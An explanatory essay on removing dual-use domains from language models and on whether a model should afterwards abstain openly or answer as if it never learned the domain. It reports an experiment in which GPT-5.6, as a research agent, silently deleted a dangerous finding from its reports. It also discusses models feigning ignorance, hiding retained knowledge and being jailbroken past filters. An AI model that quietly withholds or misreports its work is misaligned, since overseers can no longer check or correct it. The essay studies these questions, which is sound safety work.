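# Should AI models abstain or redirect when asked about a domain that has been removed?

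## What removing a domain means and how a model can respond afterwards

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting text. It trains on billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve that prediction slightly. What the model learns about grammar, chess openings and the side effects of aspirin is spread across the same parameters, so there is no separate entry for aspirin to find and delete.

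A removed domain is a subject or capability that a developer has deliberately taken out of a model, or out of a service built on it. Developers have begun to do this because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. For example, the virology that helps one person make a vaccine could help another make a pathogen.

Users still ask about a domain after it has been removed, and a language model produces some text for any prompt, so someone has to decide what that text should be. The model could say that it cannot help or give an ordinary-looking answer in place of the real one, or the service could send the question to a different model. Which of these options is sensible, or even possible, depends a good deal on how the developer removed the domain.

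### How developers remove a domain

To remove a domain, a developer first divides the data into a forget set, whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, on which the model should stay as good as before. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case in which the data is a collection of children's stories. Every story containing "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about a fifth of the total, went into the forget set, and the rest went into the retain set. Real domains can rarely be separated with so few keywords. Removal succeeds in this case if the model becomes bad at tree stories, stays good at the others, and does not regain the lost ability after a little more training.

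The most direct method is data filtering, which leaves the forget set out of training so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first had another language model extract terms that indicate the topic from some 24,000 biology documents, then flagged any training document containing two or more of those terms. Flagged documents could then go to a classifier, a small model that scores whether a text belongs to a category, so that harmless ones could be kept. For most of training, the researchers skipped this step and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. The resulting models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer to a biothreat question on its own. They also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps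 of further training on some 300 million tokens of the missing material. However, they could still use the missing facts, and did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

Filtering can remove more harmless documents than hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants a second version with virology left in, say for a vetted laboratory, has to train that version separately.

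Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing keeps the forget set in training but controls which parameters learn from it. The gradient is the list of adjustments computed at each training step, one per parameter. Gradient routing multiplies parts of that list by a mask, whose values are often one or zero and depend on the data being processed. In a version called Expand, Route, Ablate, the developer adds spare neurons to the network, steers the learning from forget-set text into them, and deletes them when training ends.

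Selective gradient masking, the 2025 variant from Shilov and colleagues, works on the parameters more directly. It splits them into two groups, θ_forget and θ_retain, and then treats each piece of text according to its label:

- On forget-set text, the procedure computes the whole gradient and sets the θ_retain part to zero, so that only θ_forget changes.
- On retain-set text, it temporarily sets θ_forget itself to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
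- On text that the labelling classifier cannot place with confidence, everything trains as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. At any given level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge than a model trained on filtered data, though learning everything else took about 6% more computation. The method is attractive because it tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in biology, biology text that the classifier missed tends to update them too, so what the model learned from that text is removed when they are set to zero.

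The newest version has one removable module per domain. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment, they gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language a module each. Each of the four modules can be kept or removed, so a single training run gives sixteen possible models. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied the method to any of its production models.

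Unlearning instead starts with a finished model that already has the knowledge, and uses further training to damage that knowledge. One technique, circuit breaking, pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text in a direction unrelated to the original one, while keeping its activity on retain-set text steady. This takes far less compute than training a new model, but it is easier to undo. In the Wikipedia experiment, an unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of biology to get back to where it had started, compared with 92 million for the model with masked gradients.

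Finally, the developer can leave the parameters alone and block access to the knowledge. A classifier screens the user's question, the model's answer, or both, and blocks anything in the domain. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline, has a similar effect. Anthropic acknowledges that these safeguards guard against dangerous outputs but leave the stored knowledge in place, and that a determined attacker may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past them.

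### "Cannot" and "may not"

A model that never learned virology cannot answer a virology question, whereas a model behind a classifier may be blocked from answering even though it still has the knowledge. The two can look identical to the user, even in the wording of the reply.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a model that lacks the internal machinery for a task from one that merely performs it badly. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing information in its outputs, and classifies most of what is called unlearning for generative models as suppression.

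There is good evidence that a model can keep a skill it appears to have unlearned. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on chess games, let some of them learn how to respond to check, and then made those models unlearn it by running training in reverse on the relevant moves. They then resumed ordinary training, which did not reward correct responses to check. Within a dozen steps, the unlearned models were back at 0.81 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while models that had never trained on those responses moved by less than 0.03.

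Whether a model lacks knowledge or is only barred from sharing it affects more than security. "I don't know" is true only in the first case. The difference also affects whether anything in the system can tell that a question falls in the removed domain. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter meant to stop pictures of Spiderman has to be able to identify Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains information about him even if the image model does not. A service that blocks medical content must therefore have a part that recognises medical questions, whereas a model trained without medicine has no such part unless somebody adds one.

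A model may still answer questions about a domain that has been removed. According to the same paper, even if a developer deletes every document containing a particular phone number, the model may still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Presumably, it will more often produce a wrong number that looks just as plausible.

### Removal is a matter of degree

Marosi and Antal's largest experiment suggests that a domain can be partly removed from a model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text filtered to remove most of the material on Rust, a programming language, and compared it with a model trained on text that still included Rust. Both models then attempted 212 small programming tasks in Rust, ten times each. Code compiles if the software that turns it into a runnable program accepts it. The filtered model's code compiled 17.6% of the time,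 compared with 44.7% for the unfiltered model.

The model trained with Rust "removed" still wrote Rust that compiled in more than one attempt in six. But the filter had cut Rust to 3% of its usual share, not to zero, which left roughly 259,000 tokens. The experiment cannot separate what the model learned from those tokens from what carried over from other programming languages. Code that compiles can also fail to do its task, and only 3.8% of the filtered model's attempts passed the tests that came with the tasks, against 7.3% for the unfiltered model. Both models wrote code poorly, having trained on about 3.9 billion tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues trained a model of similar size on 550 billion. In the chess experiments, the gap between models with and without the missing data widened as training went on, so the gap in Rust might well be larger for fully trained models.

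The chess work does include a case in which no examples of the removed domain remained in the training data. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs, and confirmed this by replaying the games. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for models with full training. General knowledge of chess had therefore supplied nearly all of the judgement about which legal reply was best.

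In biology, too, removing a domain from the training data can substantially weaken a model's ability without eliminating it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones did. Anyone with the viral sequences could restore the lost performance, even in the largest model, with about $80 of computing time.

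A filtered model may get easy questions right, moderately difficult ones half right and hard ones wrong, with no visible boundary between them. This complicates the choice of response, because a developer can't simply assume that the model doesn't know the domain and should say so.

### One question, four possible outputs

Suppose medicine has been removed from a model, and a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, with warfarin, a blood thinner. The correct answer is that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and that the user should speak to a doctor or pharmacist first. The model might instead respond in one of four ways.

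The model might abstain openly, declining to answer and saying so. It could say "I don't know whether those two are safe together," which describes a gap in its knowledge and so suits a model that cannot answer. It could also say "I can't help with questions about medicines," which describes a limit on the service and can be true whether or not the model is able to answer.

Or it might reply that the two are fine together at normal doses. This is a confident substitute answer. If the developer arranged for a substitute or weakened answer and does not tell the user, it is undisclosed redirection. If nobody arranged it, it is a hallucination, a fluent and confident statement that is false or made up. The user sees the same sentence in both cases. Chess again shows how easily a hallucination can arise. One of Marosi and Antal's models, which had never trained on replies to check, placed about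 half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not under attack. A model without medical knowledge might similarly fall back on the reassurance it would give to an ordinary question.

The service might also use a disclosed hand-over, passing the question to another model, usually a weaker one, and telling the user that it has done so. The second model may still have enough everyday medical knowledge to give the bleeding warning correctly. But the system first has to detect that the question is medical, which is easy with a separate classifier and much harder for a model that was never trained on medicine.

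The last possible response is text that makes no sense, such as half a sentence about blood followed by something about recipes. Developers don't intend this result, but filtering can produce it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the training data of small models, and the models' answers to common health questions became about four times less coherent and ten times less correct. Circuit breaking could plausibly have a similar effect, because it deliberately scrambles how a model processes forget-set text.

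A patient who gets the false reassurance may take both pills, while one who gets an abstention or gibberish has a reason to call a pharmacist. The developer is responsible for any harm from a wrong reply, but loses customers if the model keeps declining harmless questions. In a domain such as virology, someone planning misuse learns from an open abstention which knowledge was removed and can look elsewhere, whereas a plausible wrong answer might waste weeks of that person's work.

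## The case for abstaining openly

One argument for letting a machine decline to answer rests on cost alone. In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could guess that a smudged "5" was an "S", or set the character aside for a person to check. A person's time costs money, but usually less than an uncaught error. In 1957, Chow worked out when the machine should guess and when it should set the character aside, and he returned to the trade-off in 1970.

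Suppose that a wrong answer costs C_e, an abstention costs C_a and a right answer costs nothing. If the machine has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p) × C_e on average. Abstaining costs C_a regardless. The machine should therefore answer only when (1 − p) × C_e is no more than C_a, which rearranges to:

p ≥ 1 − C_a/C_e

If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.9. A model that has lost virology and guesses on a four-option virology question has a 0.25 chance of being right, so its expected penalty is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, compared with 1 for abstaining. Without options, a blind guess is almost never right, and the expected penalty is close to the full 10. For the patient asking about ibuprofen and warfarin, a penalty of 10 is far too low. At C_e = 1,000 the threshold is 0.999, and a model trained without medicine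 should almost never be that sure of a medical answer.

Chow's rule applies to each question, not to a whole domain, which matters because removal is usually partial. A model that has lost most of virology may still answer "What is a virus?" correctly 95% of the time. Under the rule, it should answer that question and abstain on the harder ones.

The rule also assumes that right answers do no harm. That is reasonable if the only worry is the model's ignorance, but a developer who removes virology to prevent misuse is worried about right answers. We can add a term for this, which Chow did not include. Let C_m be the average harm from a right answer, taken over everyone who might ask. The expected loss from answering is then (1 − p) × C_e + p × C_m. If C_e and C_m are both larger than C_a, this loss exceeds C_a at every value of p, and the model should abstain however much it knows. For a textbook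 question C_m is presumably tiny, since nearly everyone who asks is harmless and the rest could find the answer in a textbook. In a removed domain, the model may therefore have reason to abstain because its answer could be wrong, because a right answer could do harm, or both.

### Coverage, risk and calibration

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave the general theory in 2010 under the name selective classification. One part of a selective classifier produces an answer, and the other decides whether to release it. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A developer can usually lower the risk by accepting less coverage.

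A hypothetical test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 800 on subjects the model kept and 200 on the removed domain. The model gets 95% of the first group right and, by guessing, 25% of the second. The three simplest policies compare as follows, with the same penalties as before.

| Policy | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 19% | 1,900 |
| Abstain on the removed domain | 80% | 5% | 600 |
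| Abstain on everything | 0% | none | 1,000 |

To follow the middle policy, the system must identify where it is likely to be wrong. This depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence, stated or internal, and how often it is right. A calibrated model is correct on nine in ten of the answers to which it assigns 0.9. If a model assigns 0.95 to its virology guesses but only a quarter of them are right, it will pass Chow's threshold and answer, with an average loss of 7.5 per answer.

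Besides being calibrated across all questions together, the model has to be less confident on the removed domain in particular. The model in the example gets 810 of its 1,000 questions right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported a confidence of 0.81 for every one. But 0.81 is below the threshold, so it would never answer anything.

There is reason to doubt that this will happen by itself. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, a survey by Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), distinguishes two tasks. A classifier with a reject option, such as Chow's, works on the assumption that every input belongs to some class it trained on, and it rejects an input when it can't tell which. In open-set recognition, some inputs come from classes that were absent in training, and the classifier must reject these as unknown. An ordinary classifier does this badly because it divides all the available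 space among the classes it knows, so it gives any new input one of their labels.

A developer who removes a domain on purpose is better placed than this suggests, because they have the forget set, or at least the means of finding it again, and can use it to train something that recognises virology questions. Geng and colleagues distinguish "known unknown" classes, for which the trainer has examples marked as belonging to none of the wanted classes, from "unknown unknown" classes, for which the trainer has no information. If the developer uses the forget set this way, the removed domain is a known unknown.

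### Honesty about a gap

A wrong answer about virology misinforms the user about virology. It also misinforms the user about the model, since people take a fluent and specific reply as a sign that there is some knowledge behind it. This second harm is the subject of Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They take over from earlier work the idea that honesty in a language model has two parts. Self-knowledge is the ability to recognise what it does and doesn't know, and self-expression is the ability to convey this consistently. On questions from the forget set, they count a response as dishonest if the model does any of three things:

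- It confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge.
- It makes up an explanation or a substitute for that knowledge.
- It declines or expresses uncertainty at first, then drops that stance when the user rephrases the question or mildly presses it.

An honest unlearning method must avoid all three and keep the model useful and honest on the retain set. None of the nine methods that Gu and colleagues tested did all of this.

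Their example is Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. They asked two models about it after applying a different unlearning method to each. The first method scrambles the model's internal features on the text to be forgotten, and the resulting model invented a description of the drug. The second lowers the probability of that text, and the resulting model repeated the same few tokens. Only the invented description would fool someone who had found an old box of Vioxx and wanted to know what it was.

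Gu and colleagues check the third condition by asking again after the model refuses. They take the rejection rate, the share of removed-domain questions on which the model declines or says it doesn't know, and multiply it by the share of those refusals that the model maintains after a follow-up. If a model declines 60 questions out of 100 and declines 30 of those again when asked a second time, its rejection rate is 0.6 and its two-round rate is 0.3. They intend this to test what ordinary users will see, not resistance to attackers. The condition covers factual and high-risk questions, where two phrasings of one question should get the same reply, and they don't object to varied answers in creative tasks.

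The definition bears on whether a model should abstain or substitute. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich proposed an unlearning method that replaces forgotten facts with plausible alternatives. Gu and colleagues do not count this as honest behaviour because, they argue, an invented substitute misleads the user more than admitting uncertainty does.

Some of this stretches the word "dishonest". A model that correctly describes Vioxx after unlearning isn't lying. The removal has failed, and the answer counts as dishonest under the first condition only because that condition compares it with what the model is supposed to know. A model that invents a description because it has nothing better may not be lying either, in the sense of saying what it believes to be false. But the argument doesn't need the word. The developer knows that the domain is gone and that a fluent answer will suggest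 otherwise, and could have trained the model to say that the domain is gone, so it is fair to hold the developer responsible for the false impression.

### What the companies have written down

The large developers' published guidelines for model behaviour mostly favour declining openly. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits models, by default, from misleading anyone, either with untrue statements or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. Models should also be forthright about their knowledge, confidence and capabilities. For cases where a model has confidential information to protect, the Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission and revealing the information.

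The worked examples in that edition show what an open refusal can look like. When asked how to build a remotely detonated bomb, the model says it can't give instructions for weapons, then offers to explain how engineers approach remote activation in safe products. When asked for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, it declines and offers to discuss the song's themes.

These rules have two large exceptions. First, the ban on lying is only a default, which a company building on the model can switch off with an explicit instruction. In one approved example, a business tells its chatbot, Fred, to deny knowing whether it runs on GPT-4, and Fred tells the user that it isn't sure. Second, if the model can't give a straightforward answer without revealing dangerous or confidential information, OpenAI wanted it to reply as if it had never known that information. In the example, a user describes mixing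 three chemicals in a certain order, hoping the model will confirm that this makes a weapon. The approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such application, and a flat refusal counts as a violation. OpenAI calls the approved reply a lie of omission, which seems too lenient if the model recognises the recipe, because "I'm not aware of any" is then untrue. OpenAI expected such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

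OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance is now organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that bluffs about a removed domain is not truthful about what it knows or how uncertain it is. The older rules are probably still a fair guide to the company's thinking, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, though the passage on lying is among those he comments on.

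Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that Claude should be open about declining. It should not hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic considers a form of dishonesty. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, but it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere, even if a business deploying it has given other instructions. On this point Anthropic gives businesses less freedom than OpenAI gave Fred's owner.

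Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The rule is mainly about control, but it also means Microsoft accepts visible failure, which removes one motive for disguising it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A November 2026 experiment, described in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), cast several models as research agents who had made a discovery, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Each model had to write a report on the discovery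 and some routine findings. The prompt never described the discovery as dangerous, but it did include the information that reports often leak to the military. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the runs it deleted the result and didn't report it at all. OpenAI's newer Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and always said so when they did.

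Nobody had removed a domain from these models, and GPT-5.6 was withholding something on its own initiative, arguably for a good reason. But if the agent reports that it has destroyed a result it judged too dangerous, the organisation receiving the report can object, investigate or change the agent's instructions. It can do none of these things after a routine report, because it doesn't know there is anything to ask about. A user who receives a quietly weakened answer is in the same position.

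### Silent removal as censorship

So far the removed domain has been something like virology, which many people would be content to see restricted, but the technique works just as well on other subjects. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods researchers developed to make models safe are also tools for censorship, since a developer can withhold a historical fact or a political opinion with the same techniques used to withhold instructions for a bomb. They accept that people disagree about where legitimate restriction ends. Even on a strict definition, they count two things as misuse: violating internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, and serving a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

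Their main evidence comes from China. Companies there compile lists of problematic keywords to filter their training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues used a list of technical terms to filter for biothreats. The state regulator reportedly also requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also see this danger outside government. They cite Elon Musk, who announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and its tone quickly changed.

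A model that abstains openly makes this kind of control easier to notice. OpenAI's 2025 rules give the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. One rejected reply pleasantly describes the square's monuments and cultural heritage without mentioning the 1989 massacre. A student who had never heard of the massacre could read it and come away satisfied. Another rejected reply is that the subject is outside the model's current scope. A student who gets this reply at least learns that somebody doesn't want the question answered, and can ask elsewhere. Researchers can also count such refusals and compare them between countries and companies, which is much harder to do with evasions that read like normal answers.

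OpenAI rightly rejects both replies. Announcing that you are censoring history doesn't make it acceptable. The Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Ernie Bot openly refuse to discuss Tiananmen, and users still can't get the information from them.

I think a norm of abstaining openly would indirectly help expose censorship, even though a government that wants to hide something is unlikely to train its models to admit it. If reputable developers always disclose what they have removed, an undisclosed gap is a sign that something is wrong. That sign is lost if they routinely cover gaps with substitute answers, even for good reasons, because nobody can then tell their models apart from a censor's.

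Abstaining in conversation can't inform users of every gap. Ball and Hackemann report that even Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. Their developers didn't plan that gap, so they could not have trained the models to announce it. When developers remove a domain deliberately, users find out only if they happen to ask about it. A public list of removed domains would reach people who never thought to ask.

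### Tedium, and the false "I don't know"

The practical complaint about abstention is that it is tedious. A first-year student who asks thirty questions about viruses and gets a polite refusal each time will switch to another product, possibly a worse one. In Chow's terms, the complaint is that C_a is higher than the developer assumes.

With C_e = 10, a blind guess among four options has an expected loss of 7.5, so it beats abstaining only if a refusal is more than three-quarters as bad as being misled. Few people would rate a refusal that badly on a question that matters. But if the model has an 80% chance of being right about an easy, harmless question, answering has an expected loss of only 2, so the model should answer if refusing has a loss of 3. The complaint is therefore a good argument against refusing everything that mentions a virus, but a poor one against refusing questions the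 model would get wrong.

OpenAI's examples support the same conclusion, since needless refusals count as violations in them, just as harmful answers do. When a user asks for a mayor's contact details, the model should give the office number and decline only if the user asks for the personal one. An abstention can also be short and tell the user where to go next, as in "I can't advise on combining medicines, but a pharmacist can tell you in a few minutes."

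The remaining conflict is over whose losses count. An abstention can lose the developer an annoyed customer, while a wrong answer can harm the patient. A developer who considers only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too low. Chow's rule does not prevent this, which is one reason to want the commitment in writing.

The other complaint, that abstaining can be untruthful, is correct. If a classifier is blocking a model that knows plenty of virology, "I don't know" is a lie, produced by a policy that was defended as honest. The same can happen with models that have supposedly unlearned a domain. Gu and colleagues use the term "masked knowledge" for cases where a model has learned to claim ignorance but keeps much of what it was meant to forget. A false "I don't know" also defeats the argument from censorship, because a chatbot that claims never to have heard of the 1989 massacre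 hides the censorship better than one that refuses to discuss it.

The complaint applies to those three words, though, not to abstaining. "I can't help with questions about virology" is true whatever the model knows. "The developer has restricted this subject" is also true, and it is more useful because a vetted researcher learns whom to ask for access. A would-be attacker also learns that there was something worth restricting, which is a real drawback. For a model with patchy knowledge, "I'm not reliable on this" is more accurate than a claim to know nothing.

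When a separate classifier blocks a request, the developer writes the message and can make it accurate. But a filtered model can report a restriction only if someone trains it to or tells it about the restriction in its instructions.

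## The case for answering as if the domain had never been learned

A model that tells users its developer has restricted virology behaves differently from a model that was never trained on virology, and much of the research on unlearning treats that difference as a defect. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "unlearning" to 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed that a deletion succeeds if the system then gives the same outputs as if the deleted example had never been there. On that view, the model should answer a virology question as a model never trained on virology would, even if the result is an ordinary-looking wrong answer.

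### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose that Jane Doe, a private individual who appears in one old news article, asks a developer to delete her data, as European privacy law allows. The developer could remove the article from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The new model would contain no trace of the article, but retraining for every such request would be far too expensive. Unlearning tries to reach the same result at a lower cost, so it is natural to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one.

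Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, make the comparison exact. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so one procedure can produce many different models. Call the training procedure A, the dataset D, the record to delete x and the removal method M. The method achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set T of possible models:

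e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The numerator is the probability that training on everything and then removing x produces a model in T. The denominator is the probability that training without x does. At ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by only about 10%. A looser version allows the bound to fail with a small probability δ. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still uses that version for whole forget sets.

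T can stand for any property an inspector might look for, so let it be the set of models that respond to Jane Doe's name with "I can't discuss this person". Perhaps 2% of retrained models would do so by chance. If the developer trains the unlearned model to always give this refusal, the ratio is 50 and ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. The special refusal therefore fails the standard by a wide margin, no matter how thoroughly the developer has deleted the article.

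A model can be numerically close to one retrained without the removed data and still reveal that the data was once there. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model with one weight per training record, where the weight is exactly zero if the record was never in the data. If a removal method shrinks the weight to almost zero, the small value that remains shows that the record was there.

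### How TOFU tests for the difference

Checking this definition directly would mean training many copies of a model, which is impractical for large ones. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed a test that takes less compute. They had GPT-4 invent 200 fictional authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then trained one copy of a model on all 200 authors and another, called the retain model, only on the authors to be kept. The retain model stands in for the retrained one. An unlearning method has to make the first copy forget 2, 10 or 20 authors and end up indistinguishable from the retain model.

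For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU computes a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer | question)^(1/length)

For a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. The right answer is a paraphrase of the training sentence, so suppressing that one sentence isn't enough to conceal what the model learned. The exponent keeps long answers from seeming improbable just because of their length. If the model gives the right answer 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, the ratio is 0.25, and the model has evidently retained the genre. A ratio near 1 means that the model gives right and wrong answers about the same probability.

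The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, then compares the ratios from the two models. It plots the share of each model's ratios below each value as a curve and finds the largest gap between the two curves. Twenty authors supply 400 questions, which give 400 ratios per model, so a gap of more than about 0.096 gives a p-value below 0.05. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality. Contrary to usual practice, a high value is good because the researcher hopes the test will find no difference.

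Before any unlearning, a model trained on all 200 authors scores around 10⁻¹⁹ when the task is to forget 20 of them. Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, including one that trains the model to answer with any of a hundred versions of "I don't know". None reached 0.05 with only two authors to forget. With more authors, some methods scored well but ruined the model. When asked about an author's plans, one damaged model began a sentence about a book series and trailed off into "running running running".

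Researchers still report forget quality, as in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), though it has known weaknesses. Maini and colleagues warn that a model reduced to gibberish can pass, since it may rate right and wrong answers as equally improbable. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that the score depends heavily on which wording of the answer serves as the reference. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that, in comparisons with retrained models generally, averages can match while individual records differ, which matters to Jane Doe because she cares only about her own record.

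TOFU's test measures only the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers, not the reply it generates. This is a bigger weakness for the choice between abstaining and substituting, because a model that declines every question about a forgotten author can pass the test while failing the definition behind it.

### Why a special refusal gives the deletion away

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about ten job applicants, none of them well known. For nine, the model gives a vague guess or asks for more context. For Jane Doe, it replies that it can't discuss this person. The employer now knows that someone had information about her deleted, and will probably wonder what it was. A model that had never been trained on that information would have given the same kind of answer about her as about the other nine.

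*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) calls this kind of result the "Streisand effect", after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Forgetting done badly makes the deleted sample more noticeable. Attackers can exploit this with membership inference, which tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Unusually good performance on a record suggests that the model trained on it, while unusually bad performance suggests that someone removed it.

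Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that for privacy, a model's error on the forget set should be only as high as a retrained model's. One version of their method first raises that error as far as possible. It then measures the error on similar examples that the model never trained on, and goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. This undoes some of the forgetting so that the deleted records don't stand out.

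Feigned ignorance can reveal as much as a refusal. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes replies from a Llama 2 chat model told to act as though it knew nothing about Harry Potter. When asked about Hermione's time-travel device, the model claimed never to have heard of such a thing, but it also addressed the user as Hermione and described itself blinking innocently and winking. The paper lists this reply among its examples of correct unlearning.

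A more fluent pretence may also be detectable. *Seamless Deception* (2026) cites earlier work in which trained classifiers could recognise models after certain kinds of unlearning, possibly just because those models had become less fluent. But in its own experiments, classifiers detected concealment even in models whose fluency and task performance were intact, and they worked on models and subjects they had not been trained on. An ordinary-looking answer protects Jane Doe only if it also matches a retrained model's answer, even in features a reader wouldn't notice.

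The privacy argument is strong when the removed information is about a person, but much weaker when it is about a subject. A chatbot that says its developer removed virology doesn't expose anyone's secret, and the developer may well have announced the removal already. Developers can have other reasons for hiding a restriction, but those reasons have to be defended separately. The next section covers Anthropic's hidden safeguards.

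### Making a model forget Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. It is the best-known attempt to make a model answer as if it had never read something. The obvious approach, running training in reverse, penalises the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, but most of those words have nothing to do with Harry Potter. In "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mostly damages the model's grasp of "my name is". And if the penalty does make "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model switches to "Hermione".

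Eldan and Russinovich instead used a four-step method to look for a generic prediction at every point in the text, meaning the word that a model not trained on the books would have produced.

1. **Train the model further on the books.** This gives a reinforced model, which is so steeped in the series that it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt mentions Harry Potter.
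2. **Replace the distinctive terms.** GPT-4 extracted about 1,500 names and expressions from the books and suggested a generic version of each. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Ron became "Tom". The original model then predicted each next word from the translated text.
3. **Subtract whatever the extra training boosted.** A model gives every candidate word a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The generic scores are:

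   v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the scores of only those words that the extra training made more likely. In the combined method, v_baseline comes from the translated text and v_reinforced from the original text, with α = 5. The fourth step fine-tunes the original model using the real text of the books as input and the word with the highest generic score as the target at each point.

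Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the baseline model and 12 in the reinforced one, while "Sarah" scores 6 and then 5.5. The subtraction gives "Ron" a generic score of 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 and leaves "Sarah" at 6, so the model learns to say "Sarah".

The method needed both subtraction and name replacement. Subtraction alone removed little of the model's familiarity with the books. For example, if the reinforced model ranks "Hermione" first where the baseline ranked "Ron" first, subtraction lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top. Replacing names alone could remove as much familiarity as the full method did, but it harmed the model's general ability more.

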